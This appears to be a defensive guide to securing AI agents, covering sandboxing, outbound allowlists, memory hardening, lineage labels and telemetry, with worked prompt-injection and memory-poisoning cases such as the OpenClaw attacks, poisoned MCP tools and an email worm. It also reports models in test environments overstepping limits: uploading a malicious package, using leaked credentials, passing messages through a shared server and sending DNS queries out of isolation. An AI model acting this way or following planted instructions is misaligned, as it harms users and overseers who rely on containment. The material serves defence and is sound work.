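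For such tasks, operators can limit the consequences of each permission. A payment agent might pay only suppliers on an approved list, up to a fixed sum per day, with a person confirming any change of account number. A patching agent might accept only software signed by the supplier and update a few machines at a time. These limits reduce the possible loss, but the agent can still cause some harm. The May guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, which would rule out many of the jobs companies want them for.

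## Separating agent components and sandboxing what they run

Permission limits work when a service, such as a file server or payment system, checks them. A command on the agent's own machine may run without such a check. In HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw, the first command let the researchers run code with the user's rights, and that code could read files and contact servers without another tool call from the model. Segmentation limits what such code can reach. The operator divides the agent into parts, such as the model's loop, its tools, its memory and its credentials, and has the operating system or the network enforce a boundary around each part.

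In February, MITRE's OpenClaw investigation listed Segmentation of AI Agent Components as a mitigation only for poisoned memory. MITRE's July catalogue lists it for tool misuse, the collection of private data, credential theft and data leaving through a tool. Neither document lists it for container escape or changes to the agent's settings, and one of the four OpenClaw cases depended on both of those steps.

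### Five boundaries

| Boundary | Stages it interrupts | What still crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process or container for each tool | Lateral movement to the host and other tools | The tool's results, which return to the model |
| File limits | Reconnaissance from inside, credential theft, changes to standing instructions | Anything in the folders that the task needs |
| Outbound allowlist | Command and control, data theft, download of more code | Traffic to approved servers |
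| Clean image for each run | Persistence | Memory, cloud accounts and files kept between runs |
| Limits on tool calls | Bulk theft, runaway spending, spread by message | The first few calls |

A container gives a tool its own file system and its own list of running programs, but it does not isolate tools that run outside it. MITRE's catalogue includes a 2026 demonstration by Microsoft's Defender research team against the version of Claude Code that runs in GitHub's automated workflows. Shell commands ran in a sandbox from which Anthropic had removed the secrets, but the file-reading tool ran outside it. Text planted in GitHub content got the agent to read the workflow's API key with that tool. Anthropic blocked such reads six days after Microsoft reported the problem. Operators therefore need to check where every tool runs, including those that only read.

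File limits restrict a process to the folders its task needs and, ideally, let it write to only some of them. If OpenClaw's commands had been unable to write to the files that supply its system prompt, HiddenLayer's script could not have added instructions there. An attack can still leave the sandbox through the agent's legitimate output. For example, a hijacked coding agent can put a harmful line in a build script that a developer later runs on an unprotected machine.

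An outbound allowlist specifies which servers a component may contact, and a firewall or proxy outside the sandbox drops all other traffic. In the HiddenLayer case, an allowlist on the command-line tool would have blocked the script's download. An allowlist on the web tool would have stopped the agent from fetching new tasks from the researchers' server, but the user wanted that tool to open arbitrary pages.

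An approved server may also carry an attacker's traffic. SesameOp, malware that Microsoft found during an espionage investigation in 2025, received commands and returned encrypted results through an OpenAI API. A company that allowed its machines to use that API would have let the traffic through. Even a fixed list of addresses can leak data. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from composing its own web addresses, but researchers at the security company Radware extracted data by having it choose among addresses prepared in advance.

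Rebuilding a container from a clean image deletes anything an attacker installed there and makes some damage quick to repair. In 2024, HiddenLayer used a poisoned PDF to make Claude's computer-use agent delete a file system. In a disposable container with no user files, the operator would lose only a few minutes. Cloud resources need separate protection. In July 2025, someone added a prompt to Amazon's Q coding extension instructing an agent to delete local files and, using the user's stored credentials, cloud resources. According to Amazon, a syntax error prevented the attack from working. A container could have protected the local files, but the cloud resources would have been safe only if the agent couldn't access the credentials.

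Rate limits cap the damage from attacks that the other boundaries miss. MITRE recommends limits on iterations, retries, tool calls, parallel tasks, spending and delegation depth (how many times one agent may hand work to another). The limits should cover the whole workflow, because a single request can set off many calls. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the need for them with a chain of steps that each looked harmless but together used up the machine's resources and disrupted its services. A cap on processor time would have contained that attack, but a cap of twenty emails an hour does little against theft, because one email can carry every password.

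### Why files and the network both need limits

To steal data, hijacked code must be able to read a secret and send it to the attacker. Completely blocking either step would prevent the theft, but an agent has to read some files and usually has to contact some servers. Limits on file access and network access therefore both have gaps, and each has to make up for gaps in the other.

| Limits in force | What hijacked code can still do |
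|---|---|
| Files only | Send out the project's files, download more code, take remote orders, probe other machines on the network |
| Network only | Read every key and document on the machine, send them through an approved server, change other programs' settings |
| Both | Send out the project's files through an approved server |

Researchers at Invariant Labs used a poisoned MCP tool to show that restricting an agent's network access is not enough on its own. The tool's description contained instructions for the agent to read credential files and put their contents into one of the tool's input fields. A network allowlist would have included the tool's server because the user had connected the agent to it. Restricting the agent's file access would have kept it from reading the credentials.

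Some data has to cross both boundaries for the tool to work. In 2025, an attacker published an MCP package under the name of the email service Postmark. The package worked normally until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week. The attacker then released a version that secretly copied every outgoing email to the attacker's address. An email tool needs the text of the emails and a connection to the email service, so neither boundary would have stopped this. A check on the model's tool call would also have missed it, because the package added the extra recipient afterwards. A gateway between the package and the email service could have compared the actual recipients with those in the tool call.

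Data can still pass between separated tools through the model. Suppose one container holds a file reader without network access, and another holds a web tool without access to files. A hijacked model can read a contract with the first tool and put its text into a web address that the second tool requests. The contract leaks even though both containers work as designed. Preventing this requires either a check on the flow of data, such as the labels in FIDES, or a model that never handles data from both tools.

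### Containers, virtual machines and operating-system sandboxes

Programs open files and network connections through the kernel, the core of the operating system. The common kinds of sandbox differ mainly in whether the agent's code shares a kernel with the host machine.

| Method | Kernel | What an escape requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Shared with the host | A gap in the rules or a kernel flaw | Writing rules that fit each tool |
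| Container | Shared with the host | A careless setting or a kernel flaw | Preparing and updating an image |
| Lightweight virtual machine | Its own | A flaw in the software that simulates the hardware | More memory and a slower start |

An operating-system sandbox restricts a process on the existing system, which suits a coding agent that needs the developer's installed tools. In the GitHub case, Claude Code's shell commands ran inside one called Bubblewrap. A container also replaces the file system, so it exposes fewer of the host's files by default. A virtual machine is the best of the three for code that may be hostile, because a flaw in its kernel does not by itself give the attacker control of the host.

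A virtual machine can add little start-up time and memory use. Amazon's engineers reported in 2020 that Firecracker, a lightweight virtual machine built for cloud services, started application code in under 125 milliseconds and added less than 5 megabytes of memory. The start-up figure excludes installing an agent's tools or copying in a large project, which will often take longer. But a model may take several seconds for each step, so start-up time alone is a weak reason to run untrusted code in a container rather than a virtual machine.

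Restrictions inside a programming language offer less protection. Researchers from three universities found 20 remote code execution flaws in 11 frameworks for building applications on language models. In the attack that MITRE records, code running in a restricted Python interpreter escaped and took over the system running the application.

Isolation also depends on correct configuration. Deng and colleagues report that misconfigured policies frequently let restricted OpenClaw sessions gain extra rights and reach tools on the host. Their threat model assumes the host's operating system is trustworthy, and containers rely on the same assumption for their protection.

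### A reader and an actor

In its February investigation, MITRE identified a weakness in OpenClaw's design, which had one agent take in untrusted content and carry out high-privilege actions, with shared memory for both. An operator can split this work between two agents, a reader and an actor. The reader opens emails, web pages and attachments but has no powerful tools. The actor has those tools and receives only typed messages from the reader, never the original text. A typed message is a short form in which software restricts the values of each field.

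The dual-model pattern and AgentSys also keep raw text away from the model that acts, but this design adds a separate container, account and network rules for each agent. This protects against malicious files as well as malicious instructions. Deng and colleagues note that flaws in software for opening media files and archives can let an attacker escape a sandbox. An attacker who exploits such a flaw in the reader still doesn't get the actor's credentials.

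Suppose Anna's company splits its accounting agent this way. The reader opens each invoice and fills in three fields.

| Field | Permitted values | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | One of 64 approved suppliers | Name the wrong supplier |
| Amount | A whole number of euros from 1 to 10,000 | Change the amount |
| Due date | One of the next 90 days | Bring the payment forward |

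These fields can carry at most log₂ 64 + log₂ 10,000 + log₂ 90 bits, or just under 26. That is about three characters of ordinary text, too little for a new instruction. The bank details come from the company's own records, so the invoice can't replace them. If someone adds a 200-character field for notes, the message can carry another 1,600 bits, which is more than enough for an injection.

A separate program has to enforce the format. MITRE recommends validating the inputs and outputs of tools and data sources outside the agent by enforcing a fixed format, checking for sensitive data and removing possible injections. A format check alone can miss a lot, such as a whole sentence in one of AgentSys's name fields.

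Messages from the actor back to the reader need restrictions too. If the actor can send free-form questions, it may include private details from a contract, which a hijacked reader with web access can leak. The actor could instead send a document number and one of a few permitted questions. A folder or memory that both agents can write to would let data bypass these checks in either direction.

The split works well for invoices because the company knows in advance which facts it needs. A coding agent has to read unfamiliar documentation and act on details that nobody anticipated, so a form strict enough to exclude instructions may also exclude information the agent needs.

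### How an attack spreads between agents

Email can carry an attack to agents in separate systems. In September 2025, Radware's researchers sent a message containing malicious instructions to an inbox connected to ChatGPT. When the user later asked for help with the inbox, ChatGPT read the message and followed the instructions. The researchers also showed how a compromised agent could collect addresses from the mailbox and send the same prompt to those contacts, whose own agents could be compromised when they processed it.

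A simple model shows how a limit on messages affects this spread. Suppose a compromised agent sends *m* messages to new recipients, and each message has a probability *p* of compromising the recipient's agent. On average, it compromises

R = m × p

others. If *R* is above 1, the attack tends to grow. With 50 messages and a 4 percent chance for each, *R* is 2, and the tenth round alone would reach about 1,000 agents. A limit of ten messages lowers *R* to 0.4. The expected total, including the first agent, is then 1 / (1 − 0.4), or fewer than two. But the limit has to cover the whole time that the agent remains compromised, because ten messages an hour add up to 240 a day.

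The format of messages between cooperating agents also affects *p*. Peters-Gill and colleagues stopped the remaining successful attacks in their multi-agent tests by sending instructions and data through separate channels. The agents in those tests all had the same operator. A company can't impose a message format on strangers who write to its staff, so it has to keep treating outside mail as untrusted, even when another agent sent it.

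Agents can also communicate through a store that their operator did not intend for messages. OpenAI found an example during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI had isolated the agents from one another, but all of them could write files to an internal server for software packages, and they used it as a message board. No outside attacker took part, but planted instructions could travel by the same route. Operators can close this route by making shared stores read-only for agents or by giving each agent its own copy.

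### The one-click attack on OpenClaw

A sandbox is of little use if an attacker can turn it off. On 1 February 2026, a researcher from the security company DepthFirst demonstrated this on OpenClaw in case AML.CS0050, which involves the flaw registered as CVE-2026-25253. The attack went through OpenClaw's gateway, the local service that controls the agent. MITRE describes the following sequence:

1. The user clicked a link, and a script on the page ran in the user's browser.
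2. The script got OpenClaw's control page to send its access token to the researcher's server.
3. The script used the browser to connect to the gateway on the user's machine and logged in with the stolen token.
4. Through the gateway, it turned off the requests for confirmation and moved the agent's commands from the container to the host machine.
5. It ran a command on the host.

The script took only milliseconds. The researcher did not need to inject any text into the model's context, so label checks and fixed plans would not have applied. The user had a sandbox and an approval step, but the token that gave access to the agent also gave access to the settings for both.

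Checking where the control page sends its token would close this route, but it would not help if an attacker obtained a token another way or if a hijacked agent could reach the gateway itself. To guard against those cases, the security settings have to be out of the agent's reach. A separate program, running under another account, can start the sandbox and read its settings from a file that neither the agent nor the gateway can change. Weakening the settings then requires signing in to that program with a credential the agent never holds.

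In February, MITRE marked the mitigations for changed settings and for escapes to the host as "Still Under Investigation". The July catalogue recommends that red teams, who attack a system with its owner's permission, try to change an agent's security settings and approval rules. It suggests using the results to improve access controls, approval of changes, monitoring for tampering and restoration from a trusted copy.

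Users can also weaken the settings. Deng and colleagues note that OpenClaw lets them turn off both sandboxing and the signature check on plugins. A company can lock these options on the machines it manages. Locking them is harder at home, where the agent's user is often also the administrator, and an attacker who gains that user's full rights can remove the lock.

### Containment at Anthropic and OpenAI

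In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of models getting past the limits on their test and training environments while working on tasks the companies had set. The incidents show how isolation can fail when capable software keeps looking for a way to finish its task. They give no estimate of how often an injection would succeed, because none of them involved an outside attack.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents comprising seven test runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. An outside partner built the exercises, in which Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python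 software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The prompt stated a restriction that the network did not enforce. A program that tried to reach an outside server before each run, and cancelled the run if it connected, would probably have revealed the mistake. Anthropic still treats secure infrastructure as only one layer of several, because it wants Claude to act properly when the other layers fail. When Anthropic recreated the exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time, so better model behaviour reduced the danger of an open connection but did not remove it.

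OpenAI's isolation controls failed to keep its models off the internet in the July test. The package server that the agents used as a message board also gave them a route out, and they entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then redrew its network boundaries. According to SecurityWeek, it wanted to ensure that compromising one workload would not be enough to reach the internet or the internal network.

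On 20 September, an agent on a training task sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. An outbound allowlist therefore has to cover DNS lookups as well as ordinary connections.

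OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the resulting design. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, a sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it does not depend on a stop function in each researcher's program. For the most capable models, output also stops if the central system becomes unavailable.

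OpenAI has its strongest models attack these boundaries continually. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that the models escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between isolated tasks. These escapes are a reason to place a network boundary outside the virtual machine as well as inside it, although most operators don't face opponents with that much computing power inside their own sandbox. OpenAI also notes that its research settings differ from customers' use of released models.

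The strictest isolation ends when people need the model for ordinary work. When OpenAI's staff start using a new model internally, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI then relies less on isolation and more on the model's training, on monitoring and on automatic checks of risky actions.

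## Protecting agent memory from planted instructions

Operators keep an agent's memory between runs so that the agent can recall a user's preferences or resume a project. Using a clean container doesn't clear that memory, so an injection stored there can influence the agent long after the email or web page that carried it has left the context.

### Kinds of memory

Agents keep information in several forms, and a single product may use more than one.

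| Kind | Contents | When the software loads it |
|---|---|---|
| Session history | The recent conversation and tool results | At every step, until newer text pushes it out |
| Saved facts | A short list of preferences, contacts and reminders | In every session |
| Instruction files | Standing instructions, such as OpenClaw's workspace files | In every session |
| Retrieval database | Pieces of past conversations and documents | When they resemble the user's message |
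| Stored experience | Notes on how the agent handled earlier tasks | When a similar task comes up |

The software loads text planted in a list of saved facts or an instruction file regardless of what the user asks (retrieval-independent persistence). HiddenLayer's additions to OpenClaw's instruction files worked this way. The software loads text planted in a retrieval database only when a query matches it. It typically converts each entry and the user's message into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and loads only the closest matches. A planted entry about invoices may stay out of the context for months, until someone asks about invoices.

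A person can read a short list or file and delete the planted line. An entry in a database of thousands is much harder to find, and a test session on another topic won't retrieve it. Even a planted line that loads into every session can have no visible effect until a condition is met, such as the user mentioning tax.

### How often memory attacks succeed

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) attacks a simulated email assistant with a single email. The assistant reads the email for its user, and the memory system stores the instructions hidden in it. After 100 unrelated sessions, the user brings up finance, health, tax, a legal matter or identity documents. The attack succeeds if the assistant emails private details about that topic to the attacker. A search program rewrites the email for each kind of memory over up to 40 rounds, so the results reflect an attacker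 who adapts. Each figure below comes from 60 runs without any memory defence.

| Memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Session history | 100% | 60% |
| Saved list | 85% | 15% |
| Facts that a second model extracts from each turn | 80% | 85% |
| Retrieval database | 85% | 80% |

The success rate did not decline steadily between the first session and the hundredth. GPT-5-mini's figure for the saved list may be low because the model has to call a tool to save something there, while the database stores conversations automatically.

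*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) summarises two earlier attacks. In MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user whose questions lead the agent to store faulty reasoning, which it later retrieves for other users. Its reported success rates range from 76 to 99 percent. MemoryGraft poisons the agent's stored experience, which the agent tends to imitate. Ten planted entries in a store of 110 made up 48 percent of what the agent retrieved.

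Condensing an agent's memory weakens planted instructions but doesn't reliably remove them. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents that ran on two commercial models. When the agents stored raw history, about 77 percent of later rounds ended in the attacker's action. When they stored a reflection or a distilled lesson, the rate fell to between about 3 and 15 percent. The paper's retrieval tests sent the agent to poisoned pages in 300 tasks before measuring anything, so those results describe a heavily contaminated memory. Das and colleagues' single-email case is a better guide to the risk from viewing one poisoned page.

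Prompt-based defences did little in Yang and colleagues' tests. Repeating the user's task, warning the model and marking untrusted passages all left the attack success rate above 60 percent. Das and colleagues suggest this is likely because software often puts retrieved memories in the system prompt, which developers train models to trust more than tool results. An instruction that the model might have ignored in an email then has the operator's authority when it is retrieved from memory.

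### Controls from writing to rollback

MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web page text, user commands and output from third-party skills in the same way, with no trust levels and no expiry. Neither the software nor the user could identify which entries came from an untrusted source. OpenClaw also required no approval for destructive actions, even when old, untrusted memory had influenced them.

The controls in ATLAS's Memory Hardening address this, and the July text says that filtering content for malicious prompts cannot replace them.

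The first control applies when the agent tries to save something to memory. Software outside the model checks who is writing, for which user and in which session, and limits the size and frequency of updates. Keeping each user's memory separate would stop an attack like MINJA from reaching other users. Das and colleagues tested a stricter rule that prevents the agent from saving anything for the rest of a session once it has read the inbox.

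Each entry that passes should include a record of who wrote it, when, and from what source. A signature protects this record. In Sharma's design, a server computes a short code from the entry's text, session, time and a secret key. When the agent later retrieves the entry, the server recomputes the code and drops the entry if the two codes differ. Someone who alters the database without the key can't produce a valid code. In Sharma's tests, this check cut the success rate of attacks using unsigned entries from 93–100 percent to zero.

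Signature checking would also have caught the lines that HiddenLayer's script added to OpenClaw's files, provided the script couldn't read the signing key. But if an injection causes the agent itself to save an entry, the server signs that entry like any other.

For that case, operators can limit what a remembered item may trigger. Das and colleagues extended the trust labels used within a single run to memory. Anything the assistant saves after reading the inbox gets an untrusted label, and a session that loads such an entry can't send email. They proved that this blocks the two-session theft, as long as the software never loses a label.

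Setting an expiry date on memory entries limits how long an undiscovered malicious entry can do harm. An attacker can defeat a simple time limit if the agent keeps rewriting the entry. In Yang and colleagues' tests with session history, ordinary injections disappeared once newer text filled the window, but one that repeatedly sent the agent back to its source remained in every round. The expiry date should therefore be based on the original source and apply to everything derived from it. MITRE also recommends watching for repeated updates written by the agent itself.

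User review works best for short lists. Das and colleagues note that a poisoned retrieval database gives the user nothing to inspect. *PerMIT* (2026), a later defence tested on their benchmark, replaces the assistant's memory with a system that has a confirmation interface and machine-checked proofs of integrity.

To roll back an agent's memory, the operator needs earlier versions known to be good and the date the instructions were planted, which the agent's logs may show. Provenance records let the operator remove only the poisoned entry and everything derived from it. Changing Sharma's signing key is a cruder reset because it invalidates every earlier memory, good or bad.

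### Summaries that lose their sources

Agents constantly write new memories from old ones, which can break the record of where information came from. Suppose Anna tells her accounting agent that she buys stationery from a firm called Northgate and pays within 30 days. The agent also reads a web page claiming that Northgate's invoices now come from a new address. It combines the two in a summary and uses it a month later to write a reminder.

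| Entry | Written by | Based on | Label if only the writer counts | Label with the lineage rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's note | Anna | Nothing earlier | Trusted | Trusted |
| Web page | A stranger | Nothing earlier | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Summary | The agent | The note and the page | Trusted | Untrusted |
| Reminder | The agent | The summary | Trusted | Untrusted |

If the software records only who wrote a memory, the stranger's claim becomes trusted as soon as the agent summarises it, because the agent's signature on the summary is genuine. When the reminder comes up in a later session, the web page is no longer in the context, and nothing connects the new address to that page.

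The lineage rule keeps that connection by giving a derived memory no more trust than its least trusted source, as FIDES does for mixed data within a run. The drawback is that Anna's own statement about paying in 30 days becomes untrusted once it is summarized together with the web page. The software can avoid some of this by keeping her statement as a separate entry and retrieving it directly.

### Testing the lineage rule

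*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) combines signatures with this rule. It records which earlier entries were in the context when the agent wrote a new one, and checks the resulting labels before any sensitive tool call. In a scripted test of three kinds of memory attack, signatures alone stopped only entries planted without a recognised key. MemLineage stopped all three kinds, including one in which the agent itself had summarised a hostile document. Because the script fixed both the attack and the agent's response, the test confirms that the mechanism works as designed but doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

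The MemLineage paper also reports a small test with live models. The agent summarised a vendor's document in one session and retrieved only the summary in the next. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent made the harmful call in 5 of 20 trials without MemLineage and in none of 20 with it. With GPT-5.4 mini, the counts were 2 of 10 and 0 of 10. These samples are too small to rule out a modest failure rate for MemLineage.

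MemLineage can count every entry in the context as a source, or it can use a second model to estimate how much each source influenced the new text and ignore sources at or below a threshold. The second method labels fewer harmless memories as untrusted, but it can lose the label over a long chain of summaries. Suppose a chain starts from an untrusted web page, the first link has an influence of 0.9, and each later link is 30 percent weaker than the one before. The fourth link is then about 0.31 and the fifth about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth summary loses its untrusted label, although it still derives from the web page.

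When no source is above the threshold, MemLineage by default treats the new entry as trusted. It does the same when the software has failed to record a source. A strict mode blocks sensitive actions that rest on a memory with no recorded source, but it also blocks the agent from acting on a reminder that the user told it to keep.

Checking each part of a tool call separately recovers some of the lost usefulness. For example, a payment's recipient and amount may come from a trusted bill even while an untrusted note is in the context. Ouyang and Hou compared this check with a rule that blocks every sensitive call once anything untrusted is present. Of 13 legitimate actions in mixed contexts, the blanket rule allowed none. The finer check completed 9, either by allowing the call or by replacing the attacker's value with a trusted one, and blocked the attacker's value in all 13.

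### Plausible false facts

A planted command usually contains something a filter can look for, such as an outside address or an order to forward mail. If the filter misses it, the software can still block the resulting tool call. A planted false fact may get past both checks. "Purchases under $50,000 need no approval from the finance chief" reads like any other company policy, and the harm comes when an employee believes it.

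In Sharma's test with 15 questions about an invented company's policies, a filter that combined banned keywords, text statistics and a comparison with normal entries missed every false policy written to get past it. Sharma also proved that if fluent text can be found close in meaning to any question, any fixed filter that judges entries only by their content will let some false entry through. Provenance avoids this limit because it doesn't depend on an entry's wording. But it only identifies the writer, and an employee with a legitimate account can also save a false policy.

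Sharma's second defence is for that case. Instead of answering from the best matches, the system retrieves *m* signed entries, draws *k* of them at random, and has the model answer from those. It repeats this *n* times and takes a vote. If *t* of the *m* entries are false, the chance that a draw contains none of them is

p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A false answer can win a majority only if at least half of the draws contain a false entry, so its probability is at most

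δ = Σ C(n, i) (1 − p)ⁱ pⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = ⌈n/2⌉ to n.

With 20 entries, one of them false, and five draws of five, *p* is 0.75 and the bound δ is 10.4 percent. In 450 trials, 8.0 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 93–100 percent without this defence. Two false entries raise the bound to 40.2 percent and three raise it to 68.4 percent, so the guarantee weakens quickly against an insider who keeps adding false entries. The defence is also weaker when the store is small. With ten true entries and one false one, 37.8 percent of attacks succeeded. The defence therefore depends heavily on limiting how many entries one user may add.

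Votes have to be counted by meaning rather than exact wording, because the true answers were phrased in many different ways while the false one was nearly the same each time. In one set of runs, counting identical strings let 93.3 percent of attacks through, while counting verdicts let through 13.3 percent.

However, the proof assumes that a false answer needs three of the five votes to win. The algorithm chooses the most common of three verdicts (correct, malicious or neither), so the votes can split two, two and one, and the proof doesn't cover that tie. The method also runs the model five times for each question, and it lowered the share of ordinary questions answered correctly from 90 to 85 percent.

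A rival method, A-MemGuard, did slightly better in Sharma's implementation, where 3.8 percent of attacks succeeded. It compares the model's answers with and without memory and uses the one without memory when they differ. This blocks a false company policy because the model has no information about the company outside its memory, but it would probably block many true policies for the same reason.

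### Storing an instruction and acting on it

An agent that has saved a malicious instruction may not act on it straight away. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) measured saving and acting separately. In the first of four sessions, the user asks the agent to find compliance rules in a document store and save them. One of the documents is a fake compliance memo that tells staff to forward outgoing mail to an outside address. Two unrelated sessions follow. In the fourth, the user asks the agent to review its stored policies and draft a status email.

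Leong ran this test on 29 hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in October 2026, after fixing a bug that had understated an earlier version's results. Seven models sent mail to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so in some runs. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly did not save the instruction.

An operator who tests only for harmful actions can miss a memory that is already poisoned. In 40 runs each, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never sent anything to the attacker, but they sent almost no email at all because the user had only asked for a draft. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send it, they included the attacker as a recipient in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively. Changing the model might also activate a poisoned memory, since GPT-5 leaked the document in one run of ten and GPT-5.1 in all ten. However, Leong did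 not demonstrate an attack that passed from one model to another through memory.

Leong also tested six defences in 5,040 runs on nine open-weight models, chosen because they were vulnerable. For the seven models with reproducible results, five of the defences left the attack success rate at 100 percent. Two of the five checked the user's message, which never contained the attack. Two checked the retrieved documents with small models that did not flag the memo as malicious, though three frontier models did when Leong tried them as judges. The fifth added security rules to the system prompt.

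Only removing the tool that reads saved values worked. It reduced the rate to zero but also eliminated most of the benefit of having a memory. In a separate test, three other models got around the restriction by finding the original memo in the document store again, and between 32.5 and 97.5 percent of those attacks succeeded. Rolling back an agent's memory is therefore not enough while the agent can still reach the poisoned source.

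None of the six defences checked what the agent was saving, so their failure is not evidence against the write controls in Memory Hardening. Storage was also more likely than in ordinary use because the user asked the agent to save any rules it found.

### What hardening costs in personalisation

Stricter rules about what an agent may remember make it less able to adapt to its user. Das and colleagues measured this effect on seven types of ordinary task. The table shows their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a retrieval database.

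| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Average task completion | What suffers most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | Nothing |
| Store only the user's messages | 5% | 89% | Recalling the agent's own earlier suggestions |
| Save nothing after reading the inbox | 5% | 71% | Recalling anything from a session that used the inbox |
| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | No single type of task |
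| Send nothing after loading untrusted data | 0% | 71% | Replying to email |

An assistant without memory also had a 5 percent attack success rate with this model, so the remaining attacks in the second and third rows may not come from memory.

Losses on some tasks were much larger than the averages. Storing only the user's messages reduced recall of the agent's own suggestions from 95 to 25 percent, so a user who had agreed a study plan with the assistant would often have to explain it again. The ban on saving after reading the inbox stops the assistant from remembering a new phone number it found in a colleague's email. The ban on sending protects best, but it makes an email assistant much less useful because the assistant can't answer email without help. The assistant could instead ask the user to approve each message, which could work if the user reads the requests carefully.

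The length limit is not worthwhile. It left the attack success rate for the saved list unchanged at 85 percent, because attackers can write short instructions too.

Das and colleagues found that the best defence depends on how people use the assistant. The ban on saving after reading the inbox gave the best balance for users who mainly want the assistant to remember things, but storing only the user's messages did better for those who mainly handle email. With the assistant that extracted separate facts, storing only the user's messages also improved performance on two kinds of email task by 42 percentage points, because memory held less irrelevant text.

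### Attempts in the wild

Companies are already trying to plant text in people's assistants. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that, over 60 days, its researchers had found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links sent by email. The companies were real businesses seeking promotion, in fields such as finance, health and law. A typical link sat behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Ready-made software lets a website owner add such a button in minutes.

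These attempts are confirmed, but Microsoft did not say how many assistants' memories changed. It said the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier in its own Copilot. In a demonstration with an invented website, the assistant saved the site as a trusted source. The planted text is an opinion about a company, which gives the attacker the same advantage as a false policy because no harmful tool call follows. The user just gets slightly biased advice.

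These links also expose a weakness in provenance labels based on where text enters. The prompt arrives in the box where the user types, so the software will treat it as the user's own, and a rule that stores only the user's messages would save it. The assistant has to record that the text came from a link and treat it as untrusted unless the user confirms it. Until products do that, users have to check for themselves. Microsoft advises them to review their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, which they can do in Microsoft 365 Copilot's personalisation settings.

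## Recording agent activity and detecting attacks

A user who finds a strange entry in an assistant's memory can delete it, but needs a record of the assistant's activity to find out where the entry came from and what the assistant has done because of it. The ATLAS control for this is AI Telemetry Logging. MITRE asks operators to log a model's inputs and outputs and, for agents, the intermediate steps, data access, tool use, installation commands and the agent's identity.

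Installation commands are worth recording because an add-on can turn malicious after many people have installed it, as the Postmark email package did. A company with a record of installations could have found every agent that used the package. A model's intermediate steps are useful but weaker evidence, because an attacker can influence the reasons the model gives for its actions. HiddenLayer's web page, for example, contained text that imitated the model's reasoning.

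MITRE also recommends logging the decisions of guardrails, the filters and checks around a model. When a label check blocks a call, the block may be the first visible sign of an attacker who will try again with different wording.

### A record of one tool call

*Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for software monitoring, sets out a common format for such records. A span records one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. All the spans from one request form a trace.

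Suppose Anna's agent reads a supplier's web page, opens her contract and, following instructions hidden in the page, emails the contract to a stranger. The span for the email might contain these fields.

| Field | Example value | When the software records it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace ID | 7c1e | Always |
| Parent span ID | a903 | When another operation started this one |
| Start and end times | 10:43:07 to 10:43:08 | Always |
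| `gen_ai.operation.name` | execute_tool | Required |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | send_email | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | call_17 | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | The stranger's address and the contract | Only if the operator opts in |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Sent | Only if the operator opts in |

With the default settings, an investigator would learn that the agent sent an email at 10:43, but not who received it or what it contained.

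The parent span identifies the agent. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, it can include the agent's ID, name and version, as well as IDs for the conversation and the data source. The conversation ID connects events within one session. HiddenLayer's attack ran over many sessions, so an investigator would have had to connect them through the agent's ID.

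These conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. The field names above come from the version published before the move. Products are adopting the format anyway. In October, Anthropic began a public beta that exports traces from its Claude Platform to customers' own monitoring tools, according to *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026).

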